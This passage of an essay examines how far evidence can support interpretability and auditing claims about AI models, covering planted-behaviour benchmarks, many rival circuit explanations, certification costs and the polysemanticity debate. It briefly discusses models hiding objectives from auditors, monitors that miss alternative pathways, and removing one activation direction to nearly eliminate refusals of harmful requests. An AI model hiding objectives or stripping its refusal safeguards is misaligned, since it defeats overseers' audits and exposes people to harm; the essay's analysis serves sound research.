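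But that depends on good methods passing 90% of the time. If the planted behaviours are so unlike real ones that a good method passes only 60% of the time, a pass raises confidence to 55% and a failure lowers it to 44%, so the benchmark is hardly worth running. People who disagree about known-answer tests often disagree about this pass rate. Jonas and Kording think any method able to explain a brain should cope with a chip. A neuroscientist who thinks brains are organised quite differently can keep using a method that fails on the chip, because they can expect good methods to fail there.

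Sheshadri and colleagues point out that the narrow training used to plant behaviours changes a small and readable part of a model's internal activity. If so, tools that look inside a model should find planted behaviours more easily than faults that developed gradually and are spread more widely. The tools helped little even with this advantage, which counts fairly heavily against them, at least as this agent used them. By the same reasoning, a success with such a tool on planted behaviours is weaker evidence that it would work on other faults.

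Tuning makes a pass even weaker evidence, because it raises the pass rate of methods that don't work elsewhere. Sheshadri and colleagues tuned their tools on 12 models, all with the weaker training against confessing, and the tools that examine a model's internals did best on models with that training. The stronger training may be harder to overcome, but some of the difference could come from tuning. Keeping the final test cases secret from the developers would help. So would building the cases in several unrelated ways, because a method tuned to the quirks of one construction will probably fail on another. The set of 56 models partly did this, and the variety among them exposed the weakness of the text-continuation tool.

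### Predictions about cases nobody planted

Much of this uncertainty would go away if researchers recorded their methods' results on natural cases before the correct answers became available. Developers then couldn't tune a method to the answer, and there would be no artificial cases whose realism could be disputed.

Drug researchers have tested their methods on an unknown answer at least once. In 2019 Elisabetta Patorno and colleagues, some of whom also worked on RCT-DUPLICATE, used insurance claims to predict the result of CAROLINA, a trial comparing two diabetes drugs, before it was reported. They estimated that patients on linagliptin would have heart attacks, strokes or cardiovascular deaths at 0.91 times the rate of patients on glimepiride, with a confidence interval from 0.79 to 1.05. The figure in the trial was 0.98. The prediction carried some risk of being wrong, because many earlier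 observational studies had suggested that drugs like glimepiride harm the heart. But this is one trial, and a few dozen such predictions, including some about large effects, would be far better evidence than another hundred emulations of trials whose results are already public.

AI companies could run a similar test whenever they release a model. Auditors would write down which unwanted behaviours they expect, how often and in response to what kinds of request, and which ones they think they have ruled out. Six months later, someone else would compare the list with what users and the company's staff had found. For example, GPT-4o's flattery would have counted somewhat in favour of an audit that had predicted it and somewhat against one that had ruled it out.

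This works for behaviour that shows up in ordinary use. A model that successfully hides an objective might never give users anything to report, so six months without reports would be about equally likely whether the auditors had correctly ruled out a hidden objective or missed one. The auditors may then never find out whether they were right, unless someone later traces the objective to a fault in the training data or the scoring system.

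## Whether evidence can single out one explanation

Suppose an auditor's explanation of a model passes every test anyone has tried. A different explanation might have passed them all too. If so, the tests give no reason to prefer the first. Philosophers call this underdetermination.

### Theories nobody has thought of

The American philosopher W. V. Quine took Duhem's point further in 1951. He thought people test their beliefs together, so anyone can keep a favourite claim, whatever happens, by changing enough of the others. He later argued that two complete theories of the world could conflict and still fit every possible observation. Critics ask for examples, and good ones are rare. Tycho's and Copernicus's schemes, for instance, fitted the observations equally well only until someone measured the yearly shift of the stars.

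In 2006, Kyle Stanford raised the more practical worry that scientists usually pick the best theory they have thought of, and have repeatedly failed to think of the one that later replaced it. Darwin supposed that every part of a parent's body sheds particles, which collect in the reproductive organs and shape the child. Stanford argues that Darwin never seriously considered that parent and child might be alike because both grew from the same inherited material. If so, Darwin couldn't have calculated a fair likelihood ratio for his theory, because the denominator has to include rivals that nobody has written down.

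It is hard to say how serious either problem is because nobody can list every possible theory of heredity. But researchers can list every explanation of a given kind for a very small neural network and count how many fit the evidence.

### Counting the explanations of a tiny network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. Explaining the network requires identifying the steps it goes through and the neurons that carry them out.

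The team first looked for the part of the network that computes the answer, and then for the steps it follows. They listed every circuit, meaning every subset of the network's neurons and connections, and ran each one as a separate network. Eighty-five circuits gave the right answer every time.

They then tried to read each neuron in these circuits as a logic gate. The following example uses invented numbers to show how one neuron might respond to two others.

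| First input | Second input | Activation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.4 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.9 |

To call this neuron a gate, a researcher has to choose a threshold above which activations count as 1 and below which they count as 0. Three different readings fit the numbers perfectly, depending on the threshold. If it is between 0.1 and 0.4, the neuron computes "at least one input is 1". If it is between 0.4 and 0.5, the neuron copies the first input. If it is between 0.5 and 0.9, the neuron computes "both inputs are 1".

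The team worked through each circuit one layer at a time, because the reading of one neuron determines what the next one appears to receive. When several lines were possible, they followed each one, and when none was, they dropped that reading. They counted two readings as one if the only difference was that the names 0 and 1 were swapped. The circuits had 535.8 readings each on average, or 45,543 altogether.

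Next, the team started with a program's intermediate steps and searched for neurons that matched them. XOR can be computed in more than one way. A program can check that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1, or it can check whether the first is 1 without the second or the second without the first. The team took two candidate programs and used interchange interventions to test their intermediate steps against every possible group of neurons. After the team dropped matches that were only narrower versions of others, 159 with perfect accuracy remained, including some for each program.

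Méloux and colleagues call two explanations incompatible if they explain the same behaviour and simplify it in the same way, but involve different steps or places. By this definition, most of the 45,702 explanations conflict. The figure probably overstates the disagreement, since a large circuit may contain a smaller one that also works. But some of the differences are real, because a neuron that signals "both" does a different job from one that signals "at least one". The count also leaves out explanations in which a gate is spread over several neurons.

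Larger networks had more explanations. The median network had 38 circuit readings with two neurons in each hidden layer and 910,000 with five, even though the team examined only the sparser circuits in the five-neuron case. The median number of matches to a program rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one match, and none had exactly one circuit reading. Training a network on several gates at once reduced the number of explanations, up to about four gates, perhaps because the extra tasks left less spare capacity.

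### When a question has one answer

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, which shares some of its authors with the XOR study, borrows the idea of identifiability from statistics. Whether evidence can pick out one explanation of a given behaviour depends on three choices. A researcher has to choose the queries that an explanation must answer, such as "what will the network output if I set this neuron to 1?", the explanations that are admissible, such as all circuits, and a measure of error. The score of an explanation is then

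error = average over the queries of the distance between the network's answer and the explanation's answer

The task is identifiable if exactly one admissible explanation has the lowest error, apart from differences that the researcher has agreed to ignore.

A network with two internal units, A and B, is enough to show how this can fail. Both units copy the input, and the output is 1 if at least one of them is 1. The admissible explanations are "neither unit matters", "A does the work", "B does the work" and "both do". Each explanation predicts what the network would do if the units it leaves out were stuck at 0. If the input is 1 half the time, the predictions are wrong this often:

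| Explanation | Network left alone | A set to 1 | B set to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| A alone | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| B alone | 0% | 50% | 0% |
| Both | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Observing the network leaves three explanations that fit perfectly. Preferring the simplest doesn't single one out, because "A alone" and "B alone" are equally simple and the network treats A and B exactly alike. Setting each unit to 1 reveals the correct explanation, which is the least simple of the three.

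Using fewer queries can only add to the list of perfect explanations, so a researcher can't make a question identifiable that way. Restricting which explanations are admissible does work, but the single answer then partly reflects an assumption. *Position* (2026) criticizes interpretability researchers for rarely stating such assumptions. For instance, someone who says that a sparse autoencoder has found a model's features is assuming that the autoencoder's dictionary matches those features and not a rotated version of them.

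### Many circuits in one language model

Toy networks may be unusually ambiguous, but Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) found the same problem in a real language model, GPT-2, using the same sentences about Mary and John. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, they searched for a small set of connections that could do the task with everything else switched off, then searched again with a penalty for reusing connections from the first set. The two sets had 1,158 and 1,289 connections and shared only 96. Either set alone was enough to select the right name every time.

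Chen and colleagues describe this overlap as close to chance. Given the sizes they report, chance alone would produce about 46 shared connections, so the real overlap is small but about twice what chance predicts. They then found 20 such sets, and the number of connections common to all of them kept shrinking as they added sets. They conclude that several mechanisms for the task coexist when the model works normally, and not merely as backups.

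Their own figures give some reason for doubt. When they removed only the first set, accuracy fell to 46%, which is no better than guessing, even though what remained included 1,193 of the second set's 1,289 connections. Either the 96 shared connections are crucial, or the second set works only when the rest of the model is switched off. A search that can pick any 1,200 or so of more than 30,000 connections may also assemble a set that does the task but that the model never uses as a unit. In 2020 Vivek Ramanujan and colleagues found that large networks with random weights contain parts that classify images well without any training. Running the same search on a GPT-2 with random weights would show how much of the result comes from the search.

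Other studies disagree about how much the choice of circuit matters. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) varied the input texts while holding the task fixed, in models with up to 1.4 billion weights, and found that circuits with different parts were functionally interchangeable. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied seven choices that an analyst could defend and found that the resulting circuits were not interchangeable. Both findings may be right, since the two studies varied different things. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of the neuron groups that a researcher would report, in three families of models. Alternative circuits were common when the model had low confidence in its answer and less common when its confidence was high. If that result holds up, low confidence would be an easily measured warning sign that the reported circuit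 has alternatives.

### Matches that are too flexible

Interchange interventions removed the ambiguity in the network with two units, but their results depend on how a researcher matches the program to the network. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if the match can be arbitrarily complicated, then under fairly weak assumptions any network can be matched perfectly to any program.

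One assumption is that different inputs always produce different activations. A sufficiently complicated match can then map each input's activations to the value that the program's variable would have for that input. The other assumption is, roughly, that some setting of the activations can produce each possible output. After a swap, the match can therefore map the program's new state back to activations that produce the program's answer. The match then contains all the program's steps, and the network need not contain any of them.

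The team confirmed this using language models with random weights. They matched a program for the task about Mary and John to these models with 100% accuracy, even though the models can't do the task. They also matched such a program to the smallest trained models they tried, which couldn't do the task either.

Most researchers avoid the problem by allowing only linear matches, which can rotate and stretch the activations but can't act as a lookup table. This is reasonable if networks store information linearly, and there is evidence that they often do. There is also good evidence that they store some information in other ways, which a linear match would miss. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how much complexity to allow. In their experiments, though, the match needed for perfect accuracy became simpler as training went on, so a researcher could report how complex a match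 has to be for the trained network and for random copies, as well as the match's accuracy.

Sparse autoencoders and similar tools provide a readable approximation of part of a model. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) used verification software to prove an upper limit on the approximation's error across a whole region of activations around a sentence. Earlier work had only measured the error on samples. In GPT-2, the gap between the approximation and the model was substantial in every layer and tended to grow in later layers. Retraining the autoencoder with verification in mind cut the proven limit by about 90% in the layer they tested.

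The features were still unstable. In the worst layer of GPT-2's original autoencoder, replacing one word with a synonym left only about 8 of the 20 most active features in place. After the retraining, the software could guarantee only that two or three of the 20 would stay in place. Some of this instability comes from GPT-2 itself, which changed its next-word prediction for 21% of the one-word substitutions.

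Proving that a stand-in's error is small also doesn't show that its features are unique, because two stand-ins can be equally close to the model and use different dictionaries of features. When Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose trained autoencoders on the same model and text from different random starting points, only about 30% of the features in one large dictionary appeared in the other.

### The unfolding argument

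In 2019 Adrien Doerig and three colleagues used two systems with identical behaviour to argue against a class of theories of consciousness. One of these is integrated information theory, which implies that a system without loops is not conscious.

Their argument starts with recurrent networks, which have loops that let units affect their own later activity. Making one copy of the network for each moment, with each copy feeding only the next, removes the loops. The unfolded network is much larger, but over any fixed period it gives the same output for every input, including any report such as "I see a red square".

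Scientists learn about people's experiences from what people say or do. According to the theory, the recurrent system is conscious and the unfolded one isn't, but both systems give the same reports. Doerig and colleagues conclude that the theory is either false or beyond scientific testing. Four years later, 124 researchers made related complaints when they called the theory pseudoscience.

He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, reply that an experimenter can record a system's internal activity. They built a recurrent network of four noisy units and a chain without loops. In both systems, the output depends in exactly the same way on the input two steps earlier. The theory's measure of integration, φ, is 0.28 bits for the network and zero for the chain. Trials that only set the input and read the output two steps later cannot tell the systems apart, however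 many are run. But recording a single internal unit gives odds of 20 to 1 in favour of the right system after about 17 trials, and recording all four gives the same odds after about four.

Observing a system's internals doesn't always decide between explanations that fit equally well. With one of the four units unrecorded, some networks produced identical data even though their φ ranged from 0 to 1.13 bits, however long the experiment ran. Intervening on a hidden unit can remove this kind of ambiguity, which matters to outside auditors if a company lets them see only part of a model.

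This answers only part of the unfolding argument. Doerig and colleagues argue that even if an engineer can tell a loop from a chain by inspecting a system's internal structure, no one can check whether the system with the loop is conscious and the other isn't, because both give the same reports. He and colleagues claim only that their results make the structure measurable, and leave open whether φ has anything to do with experience. A defender of the theory could test it on human brains and then extend it to other systems, as scientists do with most theories. But the extension to an unfolded network would remain a guess that no report could confirm or refute.

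### The price of a claim

He and colleagues also offer a general way to calculate which claims about a mechanism an experiment can establish, and what resources that requires. Their paper is a preprint and has not yet been peer reviewed.

Suppose a researcher claims that "some set of at most three attention heads carries the answer in more than 90% of swaps". Many possible mechanisms would make this claim false. The average log-likelihood ratio per trial measures how strongly trials favour the real mechanism over each of these alternatives. The information distance, D\*, is that average for the alternative that is hardest to rule out, when the experimenter divides the trials between experiments in the best way.

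If D\* is zero, some mechanism that falsifies the claim (or one arbitrarily close to it) predicts exactly the same results, and no amount of data will help. If D\* is positive, the average number of trials needed is at least

log(1/α) / D\*

where α is the accepted risk of certifying a false claim and the logarithm is the natural one. With α = 0.05 and D\* = 0.01, this is log(20)/0.01, or about 300 interventions. A 5% risk calls for evidence of about 20 to 1, whose logarithm is 3.0, and each trial contributes about 0.01 towards it.

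A set of heads that succeeds in 94% of swaps, against a threshold of 90%, has a D\* of about 0.0102 and so needs at least 293 trials. In one of the audits, certifying a set of heads with this success rate in a model with 1.5 billion weights took 532 live interventions. If the true rate were 91%, the gap would be a quarter as large and the minimum would be about 5,200 trials, roughly 18 times as many. Claims that are only just true therefore take a very large number of trials to establish.

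The team tested the method on seven language models with up to 7.6 billion weights. The tasks were choosing between two names, recalling capital cities and answering multiple-choice questions. For each model and task, the team searched for promising sets of heads and ran a pilot. Before the first live intervention, they registered their claims and a predicted range for how much testing each would need. They certified 220 of the 223 claims they audited. The amount of testing fell within the registered range for 89% of these, compared with an expected 80%, and every certified set passed again on fresh prompts.

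The team registered claims that its pilot data already supported, so the 220 successes mostly show that the pilots were reliable, not that 99% of published circuit claims are true. It is still useful to know that researchers can predict a test's cost before running it.

Researchers usually try many candidate circuits on one batch of prompts and report the accuracy of the best. This overstates its accuracy, because the best of several hundred candidates has probably also been lucky. In GPT-2 and five similar models, He and colleagues set a threshold half a percentage point above any candidate's true accuracy, so any claim that a candidate exceeded it was false. The ordinary method produced this false claim 38% of the time with 100 prompts and 16% of the time with 2,000. The new method never did in 3,600 audits. An error of half a point is small, but a reader who takes "above 90%" as a strict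 pass mark would be misled quite often.

### Certified claims with rival explanations

Méloux and colleagues found thousands of explanations for a network with six hidden neurons, while He and colleagues certified claims about models with billions of weights. These results are compatible because an experiment can establish whatever is common to all the explanations that fit the evidence. For example, finding one sufficient set of three heads establishes that such a set exists. That claim remains true even if other sets are also enough, and however anyone later interprets the three heads.

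In GPT-2, for example, He and colleagues tested all 16,384 combinations of the 14 most influential heads on the sentences about Mary and John. The smallest combination that reliably carried the answer had three heads, and no other set of three among the 14 was enough. Wang and colleagues used a quite different method and also found these three heads, which are among the four that steer the name movers away from the repeated name in their circuit.

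The experiment swapped activity between a sentence in which John gives the drink and one in which Mary does. This changed both which name was repeated and whether the repeated name came first or second in the opening clause. The swap would succeed whether the heads send the name, its position or some mixture, so it does not show which of these they send. Wang and colleagues could separate name from position only by changing them independently.

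The result also doesn't contradict Chen and colleagues, who found two almost separate sets of connections for the same task in the same model. With the model left running, He and colleagues looked for the heads that carry the difference between two sentences. Chen and colleagues looked for connections that can do the whole task with everything else switched off. There may be only one such set of heads even if hundreds of sets of connections would work.

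Showing that something is unique or smallest takes much more work. To show that no smaller set is enough, a researcher has to rule out every smaller set. In the larger models, this took about a thousand interventions for single heads and between 100,000 and 300,000 for pairs. The team could certify the exact size of the smallest set in only 6 of the 16 combinations of model and task. Even in those 6, they had not shown that only one set of that size exists.

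Across five models, He and colleagues showed that removing a single direction from a model's activations cut refusals of harmful requests from between 65% and 91% to at most 1.4%. This is strong evidence that refusal depends on that direction, but much weaker evidence that the direction represents harm, since removing a direction that represents "I am about to decline" would have the same effect.

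### What to do with several survivors

When several explanations fit, people usually keep the simplest. This is sometimes all they can do, but it adds no evidence. If two explanations predict the same result for every available experiment, the likelihood ratio between them is always 1, so the results never change the odds that the preference for simplicity set at the start. Méloux and colleagues doubt that anyone should dismiss a completely different explanation because it needs one more neuron, and in their experiments, preferring simplicity still left more than one explanation. Training rewards a network for right answers, whether or not they come from a simple program. Simplicity is easier to justify when an explanation is for people to use, because nobody can follow a circuit with a thousand parts.

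Where richer interventions are possible, they can help distinguish between explanations that fit the existing evidence equally well. They don't always narrow the choice to one, since the 159 perfect matches in the XOR network had already passed interchange interventions. Méloux and colleagues suggest also requiring an explanation to account for the parts of the network it leaves out. In a large model, some pathways may be active only in certain contexts, and nobody knows in advance which interventions will reveal them.

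*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends reporting all the explanations that survive, much as a statistician reports an interval rather than a single number. A researcher who has only observed the two-unit network should therefore report that either unit would be enough. A researcher could not go through 910,000 circuit readings one by one, but could say which neurons appear in all of them and which conclusions differ between them. Reporting the alternatives seems especially important when a company gives an explanation to a regulator, who will probably take it for the only one.

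Pluralists see less of a problem, because different explanations often serve different purposes. Physicists can write classical mechanics in terms of forces or energy, and they use whichever makes the calculation easier. Likewise, an account of what a network computes and an account of which neurons compute it can both be true. But pluralism doesn't reconcile two explanations that serve the same purpose and conflict about the same neuron.

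How much the difference matters depends on what the explanation is used for. Makelov and colleagues argued that patching a single direction can give misleading results, and Wu, Geiger and colleagues replied in part that an explanation found this way still lets people predict and control the model. That is enough for an engineer who wants to make a model choose a different name, because this takes only one working pathway. But an engineer who wants to remove a dangerous ability has to find every pathway that could supply it, and a monitor that covers only one will miss the others.

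## How untested explanations come to be believed

Researchers rarely rule out every rival before they start to rely on an explanation. Their confidence often keeps growing afterwards, partly because of new tests. The rest of the growth is belief drift, in which even honest researchers become more confident in an explanation without evidence that could have counted against it.

### Explanations that satisfy

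In 2002 Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to rate how well they understood everyday devices such as zips, cylinder locks and flush toilets. After writing step-by-step explanations of how some of the devices work, the participants rated their understanding lower. Ratings fell much less when people had to name capital cities, and hardly at all for recipes or the plots of films, so general overconfidence can't explain the drop. Rozenblit and Keil thought that people mistake being able to see or name a device's parts for knowing how the parts work together. People rarely have to explain how a device works, so they usually don't notice the mistake.

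Other researchers have also found that people say they understand something less well after trying to explain it. In 2013 Philip Fernbach and colleagues reported that people who tried to explain how a political policy works also became more moderate about it. Jarret Crawford and John Ruscio repeated the experiments in 2021 with about 1,050 people. Those who had to explain a policy again reported understanding it less, but their opinions stayed as extreme as before.

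Irrelevant detail can make a bad explanation more satisfying. In 2008 Deena Weisberg and colleagues gave people short explanations of findings from psychology. One finding was that people who know a fact overestimate how many others know it. The good explanation was that people find it hard to take someone else's point of view. The bad one was that people make more mistakes when judging what others know, which only repeats the finding. Some versions also mentioned brain scans and the frontal lobes, which added nothing to the logic. On a scale from −3 to +3, adding this detail raised non-experts' average rating of the bad explanations from about −0.7 to about 0.2. Students on a neuroscience course were also impressed, but experts weren't. In 2024 Bennett and McLaughlin combined 60 experiments and found a small effect overall. It was stronger for text than for pictures of brains, and stronger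 when people rated their own satisfaction or understanding than when they gave a verdict as mock jurors.

A feeling of insight is therefore a poor measure of whether a circuit diagram is accurate. The interventions Lindsey's team made are much better evidence than the share of graphs they found satisfying.

### Ten weak confirmations

Suppose an explanation starts with odds of 1 to 100, and ten studies in a row report results that fit it. A reader who takes each result as threefold evidence will calculate

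3¹⁰ / 100 ≈ 590 to 1 in favour

If the true likelihood ratio of each result is only 1.05, the right answer is

1.05¹⁰ / 100 ≈ 1 to 61

The reader is more than 99.8% confident in an explanation that is still about 98% likely to be false.

Readers can easily overestimate how much favourable papers support an explanation. Suppose a true explanation would lead to a favourable paper 84% of the time, and the reader guesses that a false one would do so 28% of the time. The reader then treats a favourable paper as three times as likely if the explanation is true. But if researchers drop unfavourable results and try several measures until one works, a false explanation might lead to a favourable paper 80% of the time, which makes a favourable paper only 1.05 times as likely if the explanation is true. The reader couldn't tell from the ten papers which figure is right. Published studies of ego depletion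 looked convincing in much the same way until large replications found almost no effect.

Medicine has an unusually clear record of how much evidence can go unpublished, because companies must register trials with the FDA before seeking approval for a drug. In 2008, Erick Turner and colleagues compared the agency's files on 74 antidepressant trials with the published versions. The agency judged 38 of the 74 trials positive (51%), but 48 of the 51 published trials looked positive (94%). Most of the unfavourable trials were never published, and eleven were published with a favourable conclusion.

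People also misjudge weak evidence when they can see all of it. Ned Augenblick, Eben Lazarus and Michael Thaler (2025) found that people overreact to weak signals and underreact to strong ones, in experiments as well as in betting and financial markets. Benjamin Enke and Florian Zimmermann (2019) gave people several estimates of a number, most of which partly repeated the same underlying estimate. Participants could have corrected for the repetition with simple arithmetic, but many treated the estimates as independent. Someone who reads ten papers that rely on the same doubtful measure has a similar problem, but usually can't calculate how to correct for it.

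### How citation hardens a claim

The neurologist Steven Greenberg (2009) traced the spread of one claim about inclusion body myositis, a muscle-wasting disease. The claim was that beta amyloid, the protein that builds up in the brain in Alzheimer's disease, also forms in the muscles of people with inclusion body myositis and injures them. Greenberg collected 242 papers that discussed the claim and mapped the 675 citations between them that related to it.

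Four early experimental papers, all from one laboratory, supported the claim. Six others contained results that weakened or contradicted it. Later writers constantly cited the four supporting papers and rarely mentioned the other six. Some writers cited papers that had no data on the question, and some cited a hypothesis as if it were an established fact. Greenberg also found that researchers had used the claim in successful grant applications to justify further work.

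He counted 220,553 chains of citations supporting the claim. Chains multiply quickly when papers cite one another, so such a large number is less surprising than it looks. If ten papers each cite one experiment and every earlier paper among the ten, the first has one chain back to the experiment, the second has two (directly, or through the first), the third has four, and the tenth has 512. The ten papers have 1,023 chains in total, all leading back to the same experiment.

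Greenberg's analysis doesn't show that the claim about amyloid was false, and it can't show how common the problem is because it covers a single network that he chose himself. Part of the pattern is general, though. Bram Duyx and colleagues (2017) combined studies of citation in several fields and found that papers whose authors said they had confirmed their hypothesis were cited about 2.7 times as often as those whose authors said they hadn't.

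### Explanations from machines

People can come to trust a computer program more when it explains its answers, whether or not the answers are right. In 2020 Harmanpreet Kaur and colleagues gave data scientists two popular tools for explaining statistical models, along with data containing faults they had planted. They watched 11 people work and surveyed another 197. Few could say correctly what the tools' charts showed. Many took the charts as a sign that the model was sound, and some invented reasons for results caused by the faults.

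Gagan Bansal and colleagues (2021) had people judge reviews and answer questions from a law-school admission test with the help of an AI that was about as accurate as they were. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer, whether it was right or wrong. People who saw explanations did no better than those who saw only how confident the AI was.

Both studies used older systems, but newer language models have the same effect. In a preregistered experiment with 308 people, Sunnie Kim and colleagues (2025) found that explanations made people rely more on both correct and incorrect answers. People relied less on the incorrect ones when the model gave sources or when its explanation contradicted itself. Mark Steyvers and colleagues (2025) found that longer explanations made people more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. If a model can write an equally good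 explanation for a wrong answer, the explanation has a likelihood ratio of 1, meaning it is no evidence that the answer is correct.

In *Nature*, Lisa Messeri and Molly Crockett (2024) warned that scientists who rely on AI may suffer from a similar illusion as a community. They may think they understand more than they do, and that they are exploring every testable hypothesis when they are exploring only those that suit the tools. They may also treat a tool as neutral when it reflects its builders' views. Messeri and Crockett argued that these risks exist but did not measure them. Their argument is relevant to interpretability, where language models now write most of the labels and often grade them.

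### Does each neuron have one job?

In 2020 Chris Olah and colleagues described a neuron in InceptionV1, an image classifier made by Google, that responded both to cats' faces and to the fronts of cars. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. Superposition became the leading explanation. It holds that a network with more concepts than neurons stores unrelated concepts in the same neurons because those concepts rarely occur together. If this is right, studying neurons one at a time is of little use, and researchers first need something like a sparse autoencoder to separate the concepts.

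Researchers had evidence that language models use superposition, which means representing more features than they have neurons. They built toy networks in which superposition certainly happens, and in a small language model they found a neuron that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. But a neuron will seem to respond to unrelated inputs if the network has packed features into it arbitrarily, and also if the inputs share something nobody has noticed. Such neurons were therefore weak evidence for superposition over the second explanation, no matter how many of them researchers found.

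In 2023 OpenAI had GPT-4 write short descriptions of the neurons in GPT-2 XL, an early language model. According to *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, the descriptions captured more than half of the variation in activity for only 5,203 of about 307,000 neurons, or 1.7%. *Understanding Large Language Models*, an overview from July 2026, says one reason for the poor results is that many neurons match no concept people can understand. But the figure would also have been low if GPT-4 was bad at describing neurons.

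Superposition was described with more certainty as it was retold. The researchers who proposed it had said that some neurons match a single concept. *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* says that researchers looked for such neurons and quickly learned that none existed. *What are polysemantic neurons*, an explainer for newcomers, describes how one could test whether neurons that respond to both cats and cars are responding to a shared property such as sleekness. It then says that researchers had run experiments like this and found that the neurons respond only to cats and cars.

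Nick Cammarata, one of the people who had established this view, withdrew it on 15 October 2026 in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, which argued that he and much of the field had misread the evidence. He had helped write the 2020 article and now works at Goodfire, an interpretability company. He looked at the cat-and-car neuron again and concluded that it detects a V shape. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* notes that it also responds to foxes' faces and pool tables, but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports that a revision of 30 October says the neuron does detect cats and cars, which share the V shape.

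Cammarata proposes that neurons acquire several meanings by extending from one meaning to related ones. One neuron first detected the letter sequence "iy", then also "diy", and then also "do it yourself", which doesn't contain that sequence. Someone who saw only the final set might well call it arbitrary.

The main measurements so far count different things.

| Network | What the researchers counted | Result |
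|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL in 2023 | Neurons whose automatic description captured over half the variation | 1.7% |
| GPT-2 XL in 2026 | Neurons with one main meaning, in a random sample of 500 | About 70% |
| InceptionV1's last layer, with an improved architecture | Neurons that are easy to interpret | 99–100% |
| Qwen3-32B, a modern language model | Neuron poles with one main job | Roughly 90% |

In many modern language models, a neuron's activation can be positive or negative, and the two signs push the model's output in opposite directions. Each end of this range is called a pole, so a neuron with an unrelated function at each end would count as two clean poles. The blogger thezvi, in *I Can See Everything*, points out that the share of readable neurons didn't rise from 1.7% to 90% on any one measure. Repeating the 2023 test on GPT-2 XL with today's language models as describers would give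 a fair comparison. Sampling error in the 70% figure is only about four points either way, so nearly all the uncertainty is about what counts as one meaning.

The InceptionV1 result is the hardest to explain by superposition. If neurons mixed concepts because the network had too few neurons, changing the architecture while keeping the same size and training data shouldn't have separated them. But a new architecture may change how many concepts the last layer has to carry, so the result doesn't settle why neurons in the old one mixed concepts.

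Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind said the work was interesting but did not significantly change the larger picture, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*. He thinks the essay defines "a single meaning" too loosely and that several of its examples still look polysemantic. This is a serious problem, because a clever person can find something that the items in many random lists have in common. *The Beauty of Something Grown*, a sympathetic account, gives the hypothetical example of a neuron that responds to red sports cars, shotguns, kiwifruit, warships and insulin, and then offers an explanation of the kind Adler could have given, that Italy makes all of them.

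Researchers could run a useful null control by mixing the texts that activate two unrelated neurons and measuring how often a judge, human or machine, finds a single function for the mixture. If, hypothetically, the judge found one for 95% of neurons that do have a single function and for 60% of mixtures, each finding would favor a single function by a likelihood ratio of only about 1.6.

Some labels have passed harder tests. Cammarata found a neuron that responded mostly to "pr", but also to apparent gibberish in web addresses and to some Bengali. The gibberish was encoded text, and when he decoded it and translated the Bengali, he found "pr" words. That would be a strange coincidence if the neuron responded to an arbitrary mixture of text, but this is a single neuron, and he chose to write about it.

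Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, conclude that neurons are sparse, easy to describe briefly and predictable. They compare neurons with random directions in the network. They test descriptions partly by using them to predict when a neuron will fire, which is more likely to expose a wrong description than reading the texts that activate the neuron most. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) summarises a result in which removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations in one type of model raised its prediction error by only 2.9%.

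That is an average, so the loss could still be large on rare texts. testingthewaters would like to see the methods tried on jailbreaks, nonsense, system prompts and patterns that a model has to learn on the spot. People most want to know what a model will do in these cases.

That result concerns a mixture of experts, a model that uses only some of its parts for each word. In *The Expert Strikes Back*, Herbst, Wermter and Lee found that neurons in such models are consistently less polysemantic than those in ordinary models, and that the gap widens as the model uses fewer parts at a time. Cammarata reports that the two types look roughly similar. The studies used different tests, so both may be right.

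Researchers elsewhere have also found neurons more useful than the old view implied. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026), published nine months before the essay, repeated one of the Anthropic circuit studies with plain neurons and got similar results, though it accepted that neurons tend to be harder to interpret than autoencoder features. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what neurons contribute to a model's output instead of what activates them. One neuron seemed to respond to two unrelated things, the Gospel of John and the password-cracking program John the Ripper, but in both cases it was adding the word "John". They estimate that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of cases. This is a weaker claim than saying that each neuron has only one function, because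 a neuron could still contribute unrelated concepts at different times.

Even if each neuron represented a single clear concept, the neurons might not explain a model. Nanda's example in the Hindustan Times is a neuron for pointed objects that, together with one for socks, forms part of a plan to take over the world. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) identifies a real combination, six neurons in six layers of a Llama model that together make it choose a word starting with a vowel after "an". The researchers measured the change in the model's predictions with the KL divergence, which is zero when nothing changes. Removing the six neurons gave a median of 4.99. Removing all the other neurons in those layers except four that are always active gave 0.053. So a small group can produce a behaviour, but the researchers found this group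 by searching for such groups, so the result is little evidence of how much of the model works that way.

Even if unrelated concepts never shared a neuron, superposition could still occur elsewhere in the network. GPT-2 XL has 307,200 neurons, which all write to a shared stream of 1,600 numbers. At most 1,600 directions in that stream can be fully independent, so if the neurons represent many thousands of separate concepts, the concepts must overlap there. The dispute is over whether unrelated concepts also share individual neurons.

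Researchers could retrain a network from different random numbers to test whether it groups concepts arbitrarily or by real similarities. The same odd pairs should recur if the similarities are real, but not if the groupings are arbitrary. Researchers could also examine copies saved during training and predict which concept a neuron will start responding to next.

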